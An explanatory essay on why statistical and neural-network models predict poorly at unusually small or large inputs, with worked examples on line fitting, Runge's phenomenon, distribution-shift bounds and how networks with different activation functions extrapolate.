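# Why learned models fail at very small and very large inputs

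## What it means for an input to lie at the edge of a model's range

A learned model is a function that a procedure fits to examples, rather than one that a person writes down from knowledge of the subject. It turns an input into an output, such as a house's floor area into a price, a photograph into a label, or a paragraph of text into the next word. Linear regression and neural network training both produce learned models. An animal's brain is also one, to the extent that experience adjusts the connections between its neurons. All these kinds of model tend to predict well for inputs in the middle of the range their examples cover, and worse for unusually small or large inputs.

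Fitting works by reducing error. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, set out the standard form. There are n training examples, each of which pairs an input xᵢ with its correct output yᵢ. A loss function puts a number on each miss, often the squared difference between the prediction f(xᵢ) and yᵢ. The procedure then looks for the function f with the smallest average loss over the examples:

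(1/n) × [loss at x₁ + loss at x₂ + … + loss at xₙ]

An input that is absent from the list adds nothing to this average. Whatever f does there, the fit looks equally good.

### A straight line through five squares

Suppose the examples are the whole numbers from 1 to 5 with their squares, and the procedure can fit only straight lines. The inputs average 3 and the outputs average 11. The best line passes through the point (3, 11) with a slope of 6, so its equation is y = 6x − 7.

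| Input | True square | Line's prediction | True minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −7 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 | −2 |
| 4 | 16 | 17 | −1 |
| 5 | 25 | 23 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 53 | 47 |

Between 1 and 5, including at fractions, the line is never off by more than 2. At 0, one step below the smallest example, it is off by 7 and returns a negative number, which no square can be. At 10 it is off by 47, almost half of the right answer. The error at any input x is (x − 3)² − 2, so it grows without limit in both directions. A statistician might notice that the errors run positive, negative, positive, which suggests a curve, but the average loss alone doesn't show this pattern.

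### Inside the range, beyond it, and out of distribution

The training range is the span of values, lengths or sizes that the training examples cover, here 1 to 5. The edge of the range is the region near or beyond either end, so it includes both 4.9 and 10. Data density is the number of training examples near a given input. Interpolation is prediction for inputs among the training examples, and extrapolation is prediction for inputs beyond them.

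These terms are clear when the input is a single quantity. When there are many quantities, researchers often replace the range with the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every example (for pins on a board, the area inside a rubber band stretched around them). Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, considered points scattered evenly in a ball of d dimensions. New points keep falling inside the hull only if there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d examples, which is about 11 trillion at 100 dimensions. They found the same pattern in real photographs, using 512 numbers that a trained network computes for each image in ImageNet, a collection of over a million images. With 10 of those numbers, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images, but with 30, only 1% did. They concluded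 that working image models extrapolate almost all the time, and that whether an input lies inside the hull is therefore a poor guide to accuracy.

That is a good argument against using the hull, but a weaker one against the everyday idea of being far from one's examples. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, lie outside the training hull but not very far outside, and argues that this limits how far a model can go wrong. Engelke and colleagues avoid the hull and instead associate interpolation with regions where the data are dense enough.

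Density also matters inside the hull, where an input can have training examples on every side but none nearby. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) cut connected regions out of the interior of 40 datasets, fitted models to the remaining data and tested them on the missing regions. A model made of smooth curves lost less accuracy there than LightGBM, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. They say the effect of a gap depends on its width relative to the distance over which the true function changes. For example, a model can bridge a gap much narrower than one wave of a cosine, but a gap about as wide as the wave hides its shape.

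An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the process behind the training data would almost never produce. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some researchers reserve the term for entirely new classes of object, while others include changes of style or setting. Under either usage, it is not another name for an extreme input. Suppose a hydrologist fits a model to fifty years of rainfall and river levels. Next year's record flood may lie beyond the training range, but the same river and weather produce it, and floods of that size are bound to come eventually. If engineers then build a dam, the river can stay at an ordinary level after a week of heavy rain. Each number is unremarkable by itself, but the old process would almost never have produced the combination.

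The label also does not specify what has changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about systems that learn by trial and error, where the difference may lie in the starting conditions, the observations, how the environment responds, the reward, or several of these. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that good results on one process carry over to another only if the two are suitably related. Somebody has to assume that relation or establish it separately.

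### What fills the gap where data are missing

A model returns an answer for 10 even though none of its examples lies near 10. That answer depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is its preference for some functions over others before it sees data. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) traces the formal idea to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another apart from agreement with the examples. Mitchell also proved that a learner with no bias can do no better than memorise its examples.

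Three learners trained on the same five squares give different answers for the input 10. One that considers only straight lines answers 53, one that copies the output of the nearest example answers 25, and one that considers only multiples of x² answers 100, which is correct. The straight line is closer than the copying rule at 10, but at 0 the copying rule misses by 1 and the line misses by 7.

Restricting a model to straight lines is an unusually rigid bias, since it rules out the true function from the start. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues for softer biases. His running example is a polynomial with many powers of x and a penalty that grows with the power. If the data lie on a straight line, many wiggly curves also pass through every point, but the penalty favors the line. No function is excluded, so the model can still fit a curve when the data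 require one. This is sensible advice for the region the data cover, but past the last example no data can require a curve, so the penalty alone determines whether the function bends.

### Three meanings of scale

"Small" and "large" can refer to the magnitude of a number, the size of the input itself, or the physical size of what the input describes.

In the example of the squares, "small" and "large" refer to magnitude, so 0 is small and 10 is large. The magnitude of an input depends partly on the choice of units. The length of the same bacterium is 0.000002 in metres and 2 in micrometres.

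The size of an input is the length of a text, the number of pixels an object covers in a photograph, or the number of nodes in a graph (a set of points joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule). An input can contain more or fewer components than any training example even when each component appears in the training data. For example, every word in a long novel may appear in the short texts a model was trained on.

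Atoms are about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across and galaxies about 10²¹, but an object's physical size need not be reflected in the input. A photograph of a galaxy can have as many pixels as one of a cat.

These meanings sometimes overlap. If a language model reads numbers as strings of digits, a million is both a greater magnitude than ten and a longer input. But evidence about one meaning does not automatically apply to another. For example, a network's failure on long sums does not show how well it understands very large objects such as galaxies.

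### Three causes of failure

Some failures come from having few examples near the edge. Many natural quantities cluster around a middle value. If 10,000 measurements follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about 6,800 lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and only about 27 lie more than three away, counting both ends. Those 27 make up 0.27% of the weight in the average loss, so fitting them poorly raises it very little. Even when data are evenly spread, an input at the boundary has neighbours on only one side. More data from the same source would ease this problem, but slowly.

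Beyond the edge there are no training examples, and more data from the same range will not supply them. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, trained a network of about 900 artificial neurons on 10,000 points from a sine wave, with inputs between −5 and 5, and then tested it from −15 to 15. Its predictions for new points closely matched the true wave between −5 and 5 but did not follow it outside that range. The wave follows the same rule throughout, so a change in the wave did not cause the failure. The same is true of the squares, since 10² follows the same rule as 5².

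A different kind of problem is a change of regime, in which another law or mechanism becomes dominant once a quantity is small or large enough. In *Why the universe seems so strange*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins (2005) gives the example that gravity dominates human life while surface tension goes almost unnoticed, whereas the reverse is true for a small insect. This happens because an animal's weight varies with the cube of its length, while the pull of surface tension along its edges varies with the length itself. If an animal became a thousand times shorter without changing shape, its weight would fall by a factor of a billion but the pull of surface tension by a factor of only a thousand, making surface tension a million times stronger relative to weight.

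Even a rule that is perfect within the training range fails outside it if the underlying pattern changes there. Hasson and colleagues simulated this case too, with data that followed a sine wave only between −5 and 5 and an arbitrary wandering curve outside that range. Someone who had discovered the exact equation of the sine would have predicted the outer region wrongly. The same network as before interpolated accurately there once they retrained it on examples from the whole span. It needed those examples because no analysis of the original data could have revealed the outer curve.

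Someone who has only data from the middle of the range cannot tell whether a model would fail beyond the edge because it continues the pattern incorrectly or because the pattern no longer holds there. Distinguishing these cases requires observations from beyond the edge or an independent reason to think that the pattern holds there.

### Two accounts of the failure

People find atoms and galaxies hard to picture, and their untrained guesses about them are often wrong. This may be because people have little direct experience with things of these sizes, or because their ancestors didn't have to deal with them.

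The learning-theoretic account explains failure by data density, the learner's inductive bias and the difference between training and test inputs. People directly experience objects roughly from the size of a grain of sand to that of a mountain. The brain has no examples at the size of an atom or a galaxy, so it relies on whatever bias suits solid, slow-moving things. Quantum effects also matter for atoms in a way they do not for chairs. On this account, a machine with a similar bias and similarly narrow data should make similar errors, and good experience of the extremes, if someone could provide it, should reduce the errors within a lifetime.

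The evolutionary account attributes failure to the limited range of conditions in which natural selection acted on a species. Dawkins holds that brains evolved to help bodies survive at the sizes and speeds at which those bodies operate, a range he calls Middle World. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross argue similarly, in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of their book *Every Thing Must Go*, that skill at inferring the large-scale and small-scale structure of the world made no difference to our ancestors' reproduction. The account suggests that a whole species shares the same limits, that these limits differ between species with different ways of life, and that they may resist training. It is an argument about what selection would have favoured, and neither Dawkins's talk nor the quoted passage tests anyone's intuitions. The argument also has a gap, because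 people can learn skills that were useless to our ancestors, such as calculus.

The accounts are compatible because natural selection may have supplied part of the inductive bias a brain starts learning with. Hasson and colleagues go further and treat evolution and learning as the same general kind of fitting process. In their view, a network fails beyond its training examples much as an organism may die outside its niche. The accounts differ when an individual's experience doesn't match its ancestors', as with an animal that grows up among sizes its species never encountered. They also differ for an artificial network, which has no ancestors.

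## What limited data can settle about the extremes

Some results about error near the edge of the input range apply to many learners, because they depend on where the examples lie and how noisy the data is. The simplest is about fitting a straight line to noisy measurements.

### Noise and distance from the centre

Suppose that the true pattern is a straight line, but each measured output carries random noise with variance σ² (the average squared size of the noise). A second batch of measurements would then give a slightly different fitted line. LSHTM's *Additional material*, from a statistics course at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, gives the variance of the fitted value at an input x₀:

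σ² × (1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here n is the number of examples, x̄ is their average input, and Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the inputs from x̄. The first part comes from noise in the average output, which shifts the whole line up or down. The second comes from noise in the slope, which tilts the line around its centre. *Prediction*, a section of an online statistics textbook, explains that distance from the centre magnifies a small error in the slope. At twice the distance, the error from tilt is twice as large and its variance is four times as large.

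With eleven examples at the integers from 0 to 10, x̄ is 5 and Sxx is 110. The table also gives the variance for a parabola fitted to the same examples.

| Input | Straight line | Parabola |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (centre) | 0.09σ² | 0.21σ² |
| 0 or 10 (either end) | 0.32σ² | 0.58σ² |
| −10 or 20 | 2.14σ² | 56σ² |

Letting the line bend roughly doubles the variance inside the range of the data, but multiplies it by 26 at an input of 20, where there are no data.

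Taking a hundred measurements at each of the eleven inputs would divide every entry in the table by 100, so noise alone does not rule out extrapolation if the model has the right form. Noise is a much bigger problem when the training data cover only part of the range. If the eleven examples lie between 4 and 6, Sxx falls to 4.4 and the line's variance at 0 or 10 rises from 0.32σ² to 5.8σ². Bringing the variance back down to 0.32σ² would take about 18 times as many measurements in the narrow range.

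The formula accounts only for error caused by noise. The five squares fitted earlier had no noise, so their σ² is 0 and the formula gives a variance of 0 at every input, yet the line missed by 47 at an input of 10. That miss is bias, the part of the error that remains no matter how many batches of measurements one averages over.

### Neighbours on one side

Many learning methods predict from nearby examples rather than assuming one shape for the whole range. Hastie and Loader (1993) explain in *Local Regression* why the simplest of these methods, a local average, is more biased at a boundary than inside the range.

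Suppose a model has noise-free examples of y = 2x at the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and predicts by averaging the outputs of all examples within 2 of the input. At 5, it averages 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 and correctly predicts 10, because the low neighbours offset the high ones. At 0, it has neighbours only on the right, so it averages 0, 2 and 4 and predicts 2 instead of 0. At 10, it predicts 18 instead of 20. This is one source of the pull toward the middle, the tendency to predict too high at the low end of a range and too low at the high end. Adding more examples within the range doesn't help unless the model also averages over a narrower neighbourhood, since the average of 2x between 0 and 2 is still 2.

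Hastie and Loader recommend fitting a straight line to the neighbours instead of averaging them. This removes the bias due to slope, however unevenly the examples are spaced, and leaves only the bias due to curvature. In the example, the local line gives exactly 0 and 20 at the two ends. But it is noisier there than the local average. With three neighbours on one side, the variance at the boundary is 0.83σ² for the local line and 0.33σ² for the local average, whereas at an input of 5 both have a variance of 0.2σ². The extra variance at the boundary persists however large the dataset is.

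The line is still the better choice when data are plentiful. According to Hastie and Loader, when inputs are evenly spread and neighbourhoods are well chosen, squared error at the boundary shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3) for the average and n^(−4/5) for the line, where n is the number of examples. Cutting that error tenfold therefore takes about 32 times as many examples with the average and 18 times as many with the line. With few examples, either method may be more accurate.

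### Runge's phenomenon

In 1901 the German mathematician Carl Runge described a case in which more data make a fitted curve less accurate near the ends of its range. The function 1/(1 + 25x²) is a smooth hump that reaches 1 at x = 0 and falls to about 0.04 at x = −1 and x = 1. A polynomial of high enough degree can pass through any number of points on it.

The degree-10 polynomial through 11 evenly spaced points from −1 to 1 is off by 0.04 at x = 0.1, halfway between two central points, and by 1.9 at x = 0.95. With 21 points and degree 20, the error halfway between two central points drops to 0.001, but the error at x = 0.975 is about 60, even though the function never exceeds 1. The data contain no noise, both polynomials fit every training point exactly, and all these inputs lie inside the training range.

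When a polynomial is fitted exactly through equally spaced training points, its error at any input has as one factor the product of the input's distances from all those points. An input near the centre is fairly close to many of the points, but an input near one end is far from most of them. With 11 points between -1 and 1, the product is 86 times larger at 0.95 than at 0.1. The other factor depends on the function being fitted. For a sine wave, it shrinks fast enough as points are added to keep the error small even near the ends. For Runge's function, it does not.

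Crowding the points toward the ends fixes the problem. With 11 points in the positions that the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev worked out, the polynomial is never off by more than about 0.11, and the largest error is near the middle. So Runge's phenomenon comes from combining a very flexible polynomial with evenly spaced points, and not every learner has it. But it shows that a model can fit every example perfectly and still be far off between them, especially near the ends.

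### Laws that agree in the middle

Placing data points better cannot help when two laws give nearly the same answers wherever anyone has measured. In Newton's physics, an object of mass m and speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². In Einstein's relativity, its kinetic energy is mc²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1), where c is the speed of light. The two values differ by less than 1% up to a tenth of the speed of light, but at nine tenths the relativistic value is 3.2 times the Newtonian one.

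Air resistance is a similar case at the small end. On a large ball it grows with the square of the speed, but on a microscopic droplet it grows with the speed itself, because the stickiness of the air matters more than the effort of pushing it aside. Both effects act on the ball too, but for a ball 10 centimetres across moving at 10 metres per second, stickiness adds less than 0.1% to the total resistance, so ordinary measurements would miss it. A rule fitted to balls predicts that a water droplet a hundredth of a millimetre across falls at about half a metre per second, when it actually falls at about 3 millimetres per second.

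Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a limit on what any test can do in such cases. Suppose two laws differ by a typical amount ε within the training range (the root of the average squared difference), and n examples carry normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. For any test based on those examples, there is at least one of the two laws that the test identifies correctly with a probability of no more than

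Φ(√n × ε / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. When ε is tiny compared with σ/√n, this is close to one half, the success rate of a coin toss. The limit also covers cross-validation, the standard practice of fitting a model to part of the data and scoring it on the rest.

Suppose a physicist measures kinetic energies at speeds spread evenly up to a tenth of the speed of light, with noise equal to 5% of the largest energy. The Newtonian and relativistic laws typically differ by about 0.25% of that energy. With 100 measurements, a test can identify the correct law at most 60% of the time. With 10,000, that limit is above 99%, so it no longer rules out a reliable test. The physicist could instead take a single measurement at half the speed of light, where the laws differ by more than a hundred times the same noise.

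More data from the middle of the range can therefore separate two particular laws if they differ there at all. It cannot rule out every alternative, because there are always other laws that agree more closely within the range and still diverge beyond it. If two laws agree exactly within the range, as in the earlier simulation of a sine wave that turned into an arbitrary curve, ε is 0 and the limit stays at one half for any number of examples.

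Aguilar and colleagues also tested two ways of choosing between models. A sine wave and a certain polynomial of degree 9 differ by at most about 1% between −π and π, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. In 300 trials with data from a sine wave, they used cross-validation to choose among a model built on periodic features, two polynomials and a model with no special features. Cross-validation selected the periodic model 81% of the time. When they instead scored the candidates on a narrow strip just outside the training range, they selected the periodic model every time, because the candidates' predictions had already begun to diverge there. They acknowledge that the noise was too low for their theorem to apply. The 81% rate is far better than chance, so data from the middle were informative but not fully reliable.

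Outside knowledge can take the place of such measurements. The same researchers fitted the orbital periods of 1,881 planets orbiting other stars at less than half the Earth–Sun distance, then predicted the periods of 481 planets farther out. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of distance and stellar mass had an error of 3.8% on the outer planets. A neural network given the unmodified numbers had an error of 6.9% on the inner planets and 79% on the outer ones. The logarithms work because the period is proportional to a power of the distance, according to Kepler's third law. The accuracy of the straight line therefore owes as much to this law, which astronomers have known for four centuries, as to the fitting method.

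Some assumption is necessary, but it can be weaker than a law of physics. Engelke and colleagues trace this point to the statistician Charles Stone and recommend extreme value theory as a source of mild assumptions. For a wide class of random quantities, the amounts by which large values exceed a high threshold approximately follow one family of curves, with a scale s and a shape γ. If one value in ten exceeds the threshold, the level that one in a thousand exceeds is 4.6s above it when γ is 0 and 7.6s above it when γ is 0.2. Estimating γ accurately is therefore important, but only the few values above the threshold can be used to estimate it.

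### A bound on error when the inputs change

Standard learning theory guarantees accuracy when training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, extended this to changed distributions for tasks with yes-or-no answers. A learner chooses a rule from some class of rules, using examples from a source distribution, and then applies it to a target distribution. With high probability, every rule in the class satisfies

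target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + sampling term + λ

The source error is the share of source inputs that the rule gets wrong. The divergence is twice the largest difference, across all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. Estimating it requires only inputs, not their correct answers.

Two rules that answer yes above different thresholds disagree only on the inputs between those thresholds. If source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and target inputs from 1 to 11, the two distributions differ most on an interval such as 10 to 11, which contains none of the source inputs and a tenth of the target inputs. Half the divergence is then 0.1, and the bound allows ten percentage points of extra error. If the target inputs run from 10 to 20 instead, half the divergence is 1, and the bound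 guarantees nothing because no error rate can exceed 1.

The sampling term accounts for the error in estimating the divergence from a finite sample. It equals 4√((2d ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ))/m′), where m′ is the number of inputs sampled from each distribution, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For threshold rules, which have a VC dimension of 1, the term is 0.19 with 10,000 inputs from each distribution and a 5% chance of failure. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, it is 5.6 with the same sample size and chance of failure.

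The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error on source and target that any single rule in the class achieves. It is large when no rule works well on both, for instance because a change of regime has altered the right answers. Suppose the learner has found a threshold of 5 that is perfect from 0 to 10, and is then given inputs from 10 to 20. If the correct answer stays yes up to 20, λ is 0 and the rule makes no mistakes. If the correct answer switches back to no at 15, λ is 0.5 and the rule is wrong half the time. The other three terms are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires labelled examples from the target.

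The bound therefore leaves open the same question as the two laws of kinetic energy. It is also only an upper limit on the error. In the first case it exceeds 1, although the true error is 0. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse learners that add a few labelled target examples to their training data, and show that the divergence and λ matter less as those examples get more weight.

Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, argue that bounds of this additive type are too pessimistic about large changes in the inputs. They prove a stronger result for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that they extend to complex-number inputs without breaking off or becoming infinite. For a class of these functions, polynomials and certain neural networks can reach any desired accuracy beyond the training range, given enough examples with little enough noise. How far beyond the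 range this works depends on how far the smoothness extends. For Runge's function it does not extend far, because the denominator, 1 + 25x², equals 0 at the imaginary inputs ±i/5, only 0.2 from the training range. In one experiment, a network learned a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, and its error outside the training range kept falling as examples were added, though more slowly than inside.

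This is consistent with the argument about indistinguishable laws because the class contains only functions that stay within a fixed bound over the larger region. That assumption excludes functions that match the data but exceed the bound outside the data's range. It is reasonable for many of the physical equations Adcock and colleagues have in mind, but data from inside the range cannot confirm it.

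### When almost every input lies outside

With many input quantities, even ordinary inputs are usually near the end of at least one quantity's range. If a single quantity's values are spread evenly over its range, 20% of them lie within a tenth of the range's width from an end. With three such quantities, 49% of inputs are that close to an end in at least one of them, and with ten quantities 89% are. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) concludes from this that models with many input quantities have to extrapolate even when nothing about the data source has changed.

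Balestriero and colleagues argue that lying outside the convex hull of the training images does not cause failure, because nearly every test image lies outside it and image models are accurate on most of them.

Even if images vary in only a few meaningful ways, keeping new images inside the hull may still require a very large number of examples. Balestriero and colleagues sampled points along a one-dimensional path that winds through a space of many dimensions, and found that the number of examples needed grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the path. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) derives similar exponential requirements for several other distributions.

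Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but thinks it describes the wrong space. For example, two neurons might respond to a single quantity, each most strongly at a different value. As the quantity rises, the pair of responses traces a curve. The responses to a value halfway between two training values lie on this curve but off the straight line between the training responses. They are therefore outside the convex hull of the training responses, even though the value itself is within the training range.

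To find the underlying quantities, he trained networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, then used a second network to compress the 128 responses in each network's last hidden layer into a few numbers and reconstruct the responses from them. Four to eight numbers were enough for the original network to classify about as well from the reconstructed responses as from the originals. In that compressed space, most test images lay inside the training hull.

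That finding is weaker than it looks, because with tens of thousands of training images and only four dimensions, most points will be inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had also warned that compression can make outside points appear to be inside. Compressing to 16 numbers gave a more informative result. About half the test images fell inside the hull, and distance to the nearest training image predicted mistakes more reliably than hull membership did. Bonnasse-Gahot tested only simple networks on two small image collections, but his result supports measuring the range by data density in the features that matter for the task.

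Sometimes a feature that matters never varies in the training data. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) calls predicting at a new value of that feature hyperpolation, because the input lies outside even the flat space that contains the examples. If every measurement was taken at the same temperature, for example, temperature has no spread (Sxx = 0), and no amount of such data can reveal its effect.

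The choice of features can also bring a distant input back into range. If a model receives the sine and cosine of x instead of x, every input falls on the same circle, and 3π is no farther from the training data than π. These features are suitable only for periodic functions, and even then, accuracy on the available data can favor the wrong frequency. On a set of artificial periodic functions, Aguilar and colleagues gave a network features whose frequency was 10% too low. Its error inside the training range was 0.004, compared with 0.008 for the correct frequency, but outside the range its error was about 30 times higher.

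## How different models continue past their data

The table shows how four models continue past their data after fitting the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to 5.

| Model | Input 0 (true 0) | Input 10 (true 100) | Input 20 (true 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −7 | 53 | 113 |
| Joined dots, end segments extended | −2 | 70 | 160 |
| Decision tree | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| Gaussian process | 5.4 | 11 | 11 |

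All but the straight line match the five examples exactly, and they differ elsewhere because of their mathematical forms.

A decision tree sorts inputs by thresholds, such as whether x is above 4.5, and returns the average output of the training examples in the same group. The tree here has one example in each group. No threshold lies beyond the data, so 6, 10 and a million all fall into the top group and get the answer 25. Predictions from methods that add or average many such trees level off for the same reason.

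A Gaussian process combines the data with a prior, which consists of a mean value and a rule for how closely the outputs at two inputs are related. Under the usual rule, outputs are less related the farther apart their inputs are, so the prediction returns to the prior mean far from the data. In the table, the prior mean is 11 (the average of the five outputs) and the correlation between outputs at inputs a distance r apart is exp(−r²/2). The prediction is 25 at x = 5, 20.9 at 6, 13.3 at 7 and 11.0 at 10. The model also gives a standard deviation, which returns to its prior value far from the data and so shows the user where the examples no longer affect the prediction. Someone who expects a repeating wave can choose a rule that relates outputs at inputs one period apart, and the process will then continue the wave.

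Joining the dots and extending the end segments is roughly how a very common type of neural network behaves.

### Why ReLU networks become straight

Each unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. The ReLU activation function leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with 0. If the network has a single input x, each unit in its first layer has a breakpoint, the value of x at which the unit's output changes between 0 and a sloped line. A two-layer network adds these outputs together, so its own output is a chain of straight segments and must be a straight line beyond the last breakpoint.

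This argument doesn't locate the last breakpoint, which in a large network could be far from the data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves a more precise result for an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network trained on squared error by gradient descent (repeated small changes to the weights that reduce the loss) with infinitely small steps. At a distance t from the origin in any direction, the change in output over a further step h approaches β × h as t grows, where the slope β depends on the training data and the direction but not on t. The slope comes within ε of β at a distance proportional to 1/ε, so moving ten times farther out is enough to make the remaining difference ten times smaller.

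The proof starts from the known result that training such a network to convergence gives the same function as a simpler procedure. That procedure takes a fixed, infinite set of features and fits every example using the weights with the smallest sum of squares. Each feature has a random direction w, and is linear in the input on one side of a plane set by w and 0 on the other.

The sign of w · (x, 1) determines which side of a feature's dividing plane an input x falls on, where the added 1 allows for the feature's constant term. At a distance t in the direction v, w · (tv, 1) has the same sign as w · (v, 1/t). As t grows, 1/t approaches 0 and the sign stops changing. A feature has yet to switch only if its dividing plane passes between (v, 1/t) and (v, 0). The angle between these two vectors is arctan(1/t), so about 3.2% of features have yet to switch at t = 10 and 0.32% at t = 100. Once the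 switching stops, the output is a weighted sum of linear functions and is therefore linear.

Real networks have finite width, and many have more than two layers. Xu and colleagues therefore trained networks of various depths, widths and learning rates on curved functions, and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation in those predictions, which often became linear close to the outermost training examples. The networks failed to continue quadratics, cosines and square roots.

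### When the straight continuation is correct

If the true function is linear, a ReLU network may continue it correctly, but it needs data on both sides of the origin because its slope can be different on each side. Linear regression needs only two points, which are enough to determine a straight line.

Xu and colleagues prove that the infinitely wide two-layer network can learn a linear target everywhere. It converges to the target as the number of examples grows, if the training inputs come from a connected region that extends in every direction from the origin. In d dimensions, 2d examples are enough if the inputs are d perpendicular vectors and their negatives, such as (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) in the plane.

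In experiments by Xu and colleagues, errors outside the training range were much larger when some input quantities were always positive in the training data, or when one never varied. Many real quantities, such as floor area, are never negative. Subtracting the average from every input and output puts the origin back among the examples, but no such step helps with a quantity that never varies. Xu and colleagues connect this lack of variation to misleading correlations in photographs. If camels appear only in deserts, the training images never show how the background can change while the animal stays the same.

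The target can also have corners, if the training data cover all of them. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of |x|, which a ReLU network can learn from an interval around 0 and continue beyond it with almost no error. A sawtooth with fifty teeth also consists of straight segments, but a network trained on only three teeth has no information about the other forty-seven.

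### Networks fitted to x²

Rocha and colleagues also fitted networks to x², which curves everywhere, between −3 and 3. In one experiment, they kept a ReLU network at 12 hidden units and raised the number of evenly spaced examples from 5 to 150. The error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of breakpoints the network made real use of rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement came from placing the breakpoints better.

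Better placement can't do much to reduce the error outside the training range. Even a network with unlimited data between −3 and 3 that matched the slope of x² exactly at x = 3, where it is 6, would continue along the line 6x − 9. That line falls short of x² by (x − 3)², so the error would be 9 at x = 6 and 729 at x = 30.

The sigmoid, a smoother activation function than ReLU, rises from 0 to 1 and is flat at both ends, so a network of sigmoid units must eventually level off. One that Rocha and colleagues trained on x² flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the largest value in its data was 9. Its error still grows without limit, because x² keeps rising. Rocha and colleagues describe this failure as gentler than ReLU's because the output stays bounded, but that is misleading for this target. At x = 200 the true value is 40,000, and a plateau of about 20 is farther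 from it than the 1,191 given by the line 6x − 9.

GELU, an activation function common in language models, multiplies its input by the share of a normal distribution that lies below that input. A single GELU unit is nearly flat on one side and nearly linear on the other, but a network of them can grow at both ends. When Rocha and colleagues trained 64 such units on x², the 34 with positive input weights produced a slope of 5.50 on the right, and the 30 with negative weights produced a slope of −5.93 on the left. The network returned about 1,100 at 200 and about 1,180 at −200.

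In repeats with several widths and starting points, 14 of 15 networks grew at both ends. The exception had only positive input weights, and it levelled off on the left. Between −6 and 6, the GELU network followed x² more closely than the ReLU and sigmoid networks, so a test just outside the training range would have made it look the most trustworthy.

Tanh, another S-shaped function, also levels off. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that a tanh or sigmoid network with one input approaches a constant exponentially fast on each side. The rate depends on the trained weights, so the flattening may start well beyond the last example. In their experiments, a standard sigmoid network trained on a sine wave had an average squared error of 1.172 outside the training range. A model that always answered 0 would have done better, because the square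 of a sine never exceeds 1. The error was 0.0018 on a tanh curve, which levels off as the network does.

They then combined subnetworks of different depths to give the model a wider variety of shapes. This reduced the sine error to 0.082 but raised the tanh error to 0.0076. On electricity data, the error fell from 15.0 to 11.5 over the shortest forecast but only from 12.2 to 12.0 over the longest. The combined network does better on some functions but evidently has no general ability to continue a pattern.

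A better remedy is to choose an activation function that resembles the target function, if its shape is known. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks could continue a tanh curve when the training range was wide enough to show it levelling off. Two-layer networks whose units square their input could continue a quadratic, but four-layer ones could not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

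### Falling back to the best constant answer

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, the predictions of deep networks that process images or text often approach the best constant answer instead. This is the single output that would minimise average training loss if the network ignored its input. For squared error, it is the average training output. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class, so a network trained on equal numbers of ten digits would drift toward 10% for each.

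They tested the idea on eight datasets, with several types of image network and a language model. To measure how unusual each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The easier a test set was to tell apart, the closer the main network's predictions generally came to the constant.

Kang and colleagues also examined the layers of networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, and training tunes the weights to patterns common in the training images. Rotated or noisy images matched these patterns less well, so the signal shrank as it passed through the later layers. The output then depended mostly on the constants that units add to their sums. When the researchers replaced the signal near the end of the network with zeros, the constants alone gave an output close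 to the best single answer to give for every input.

This is one way a pull toward the middle can arise, and it differs from how a decision tree levels off. For the five squares, the tree stays at 25, the output at the edge, while a model that returns to the best constant answer under squared error falls back to the average, 11.

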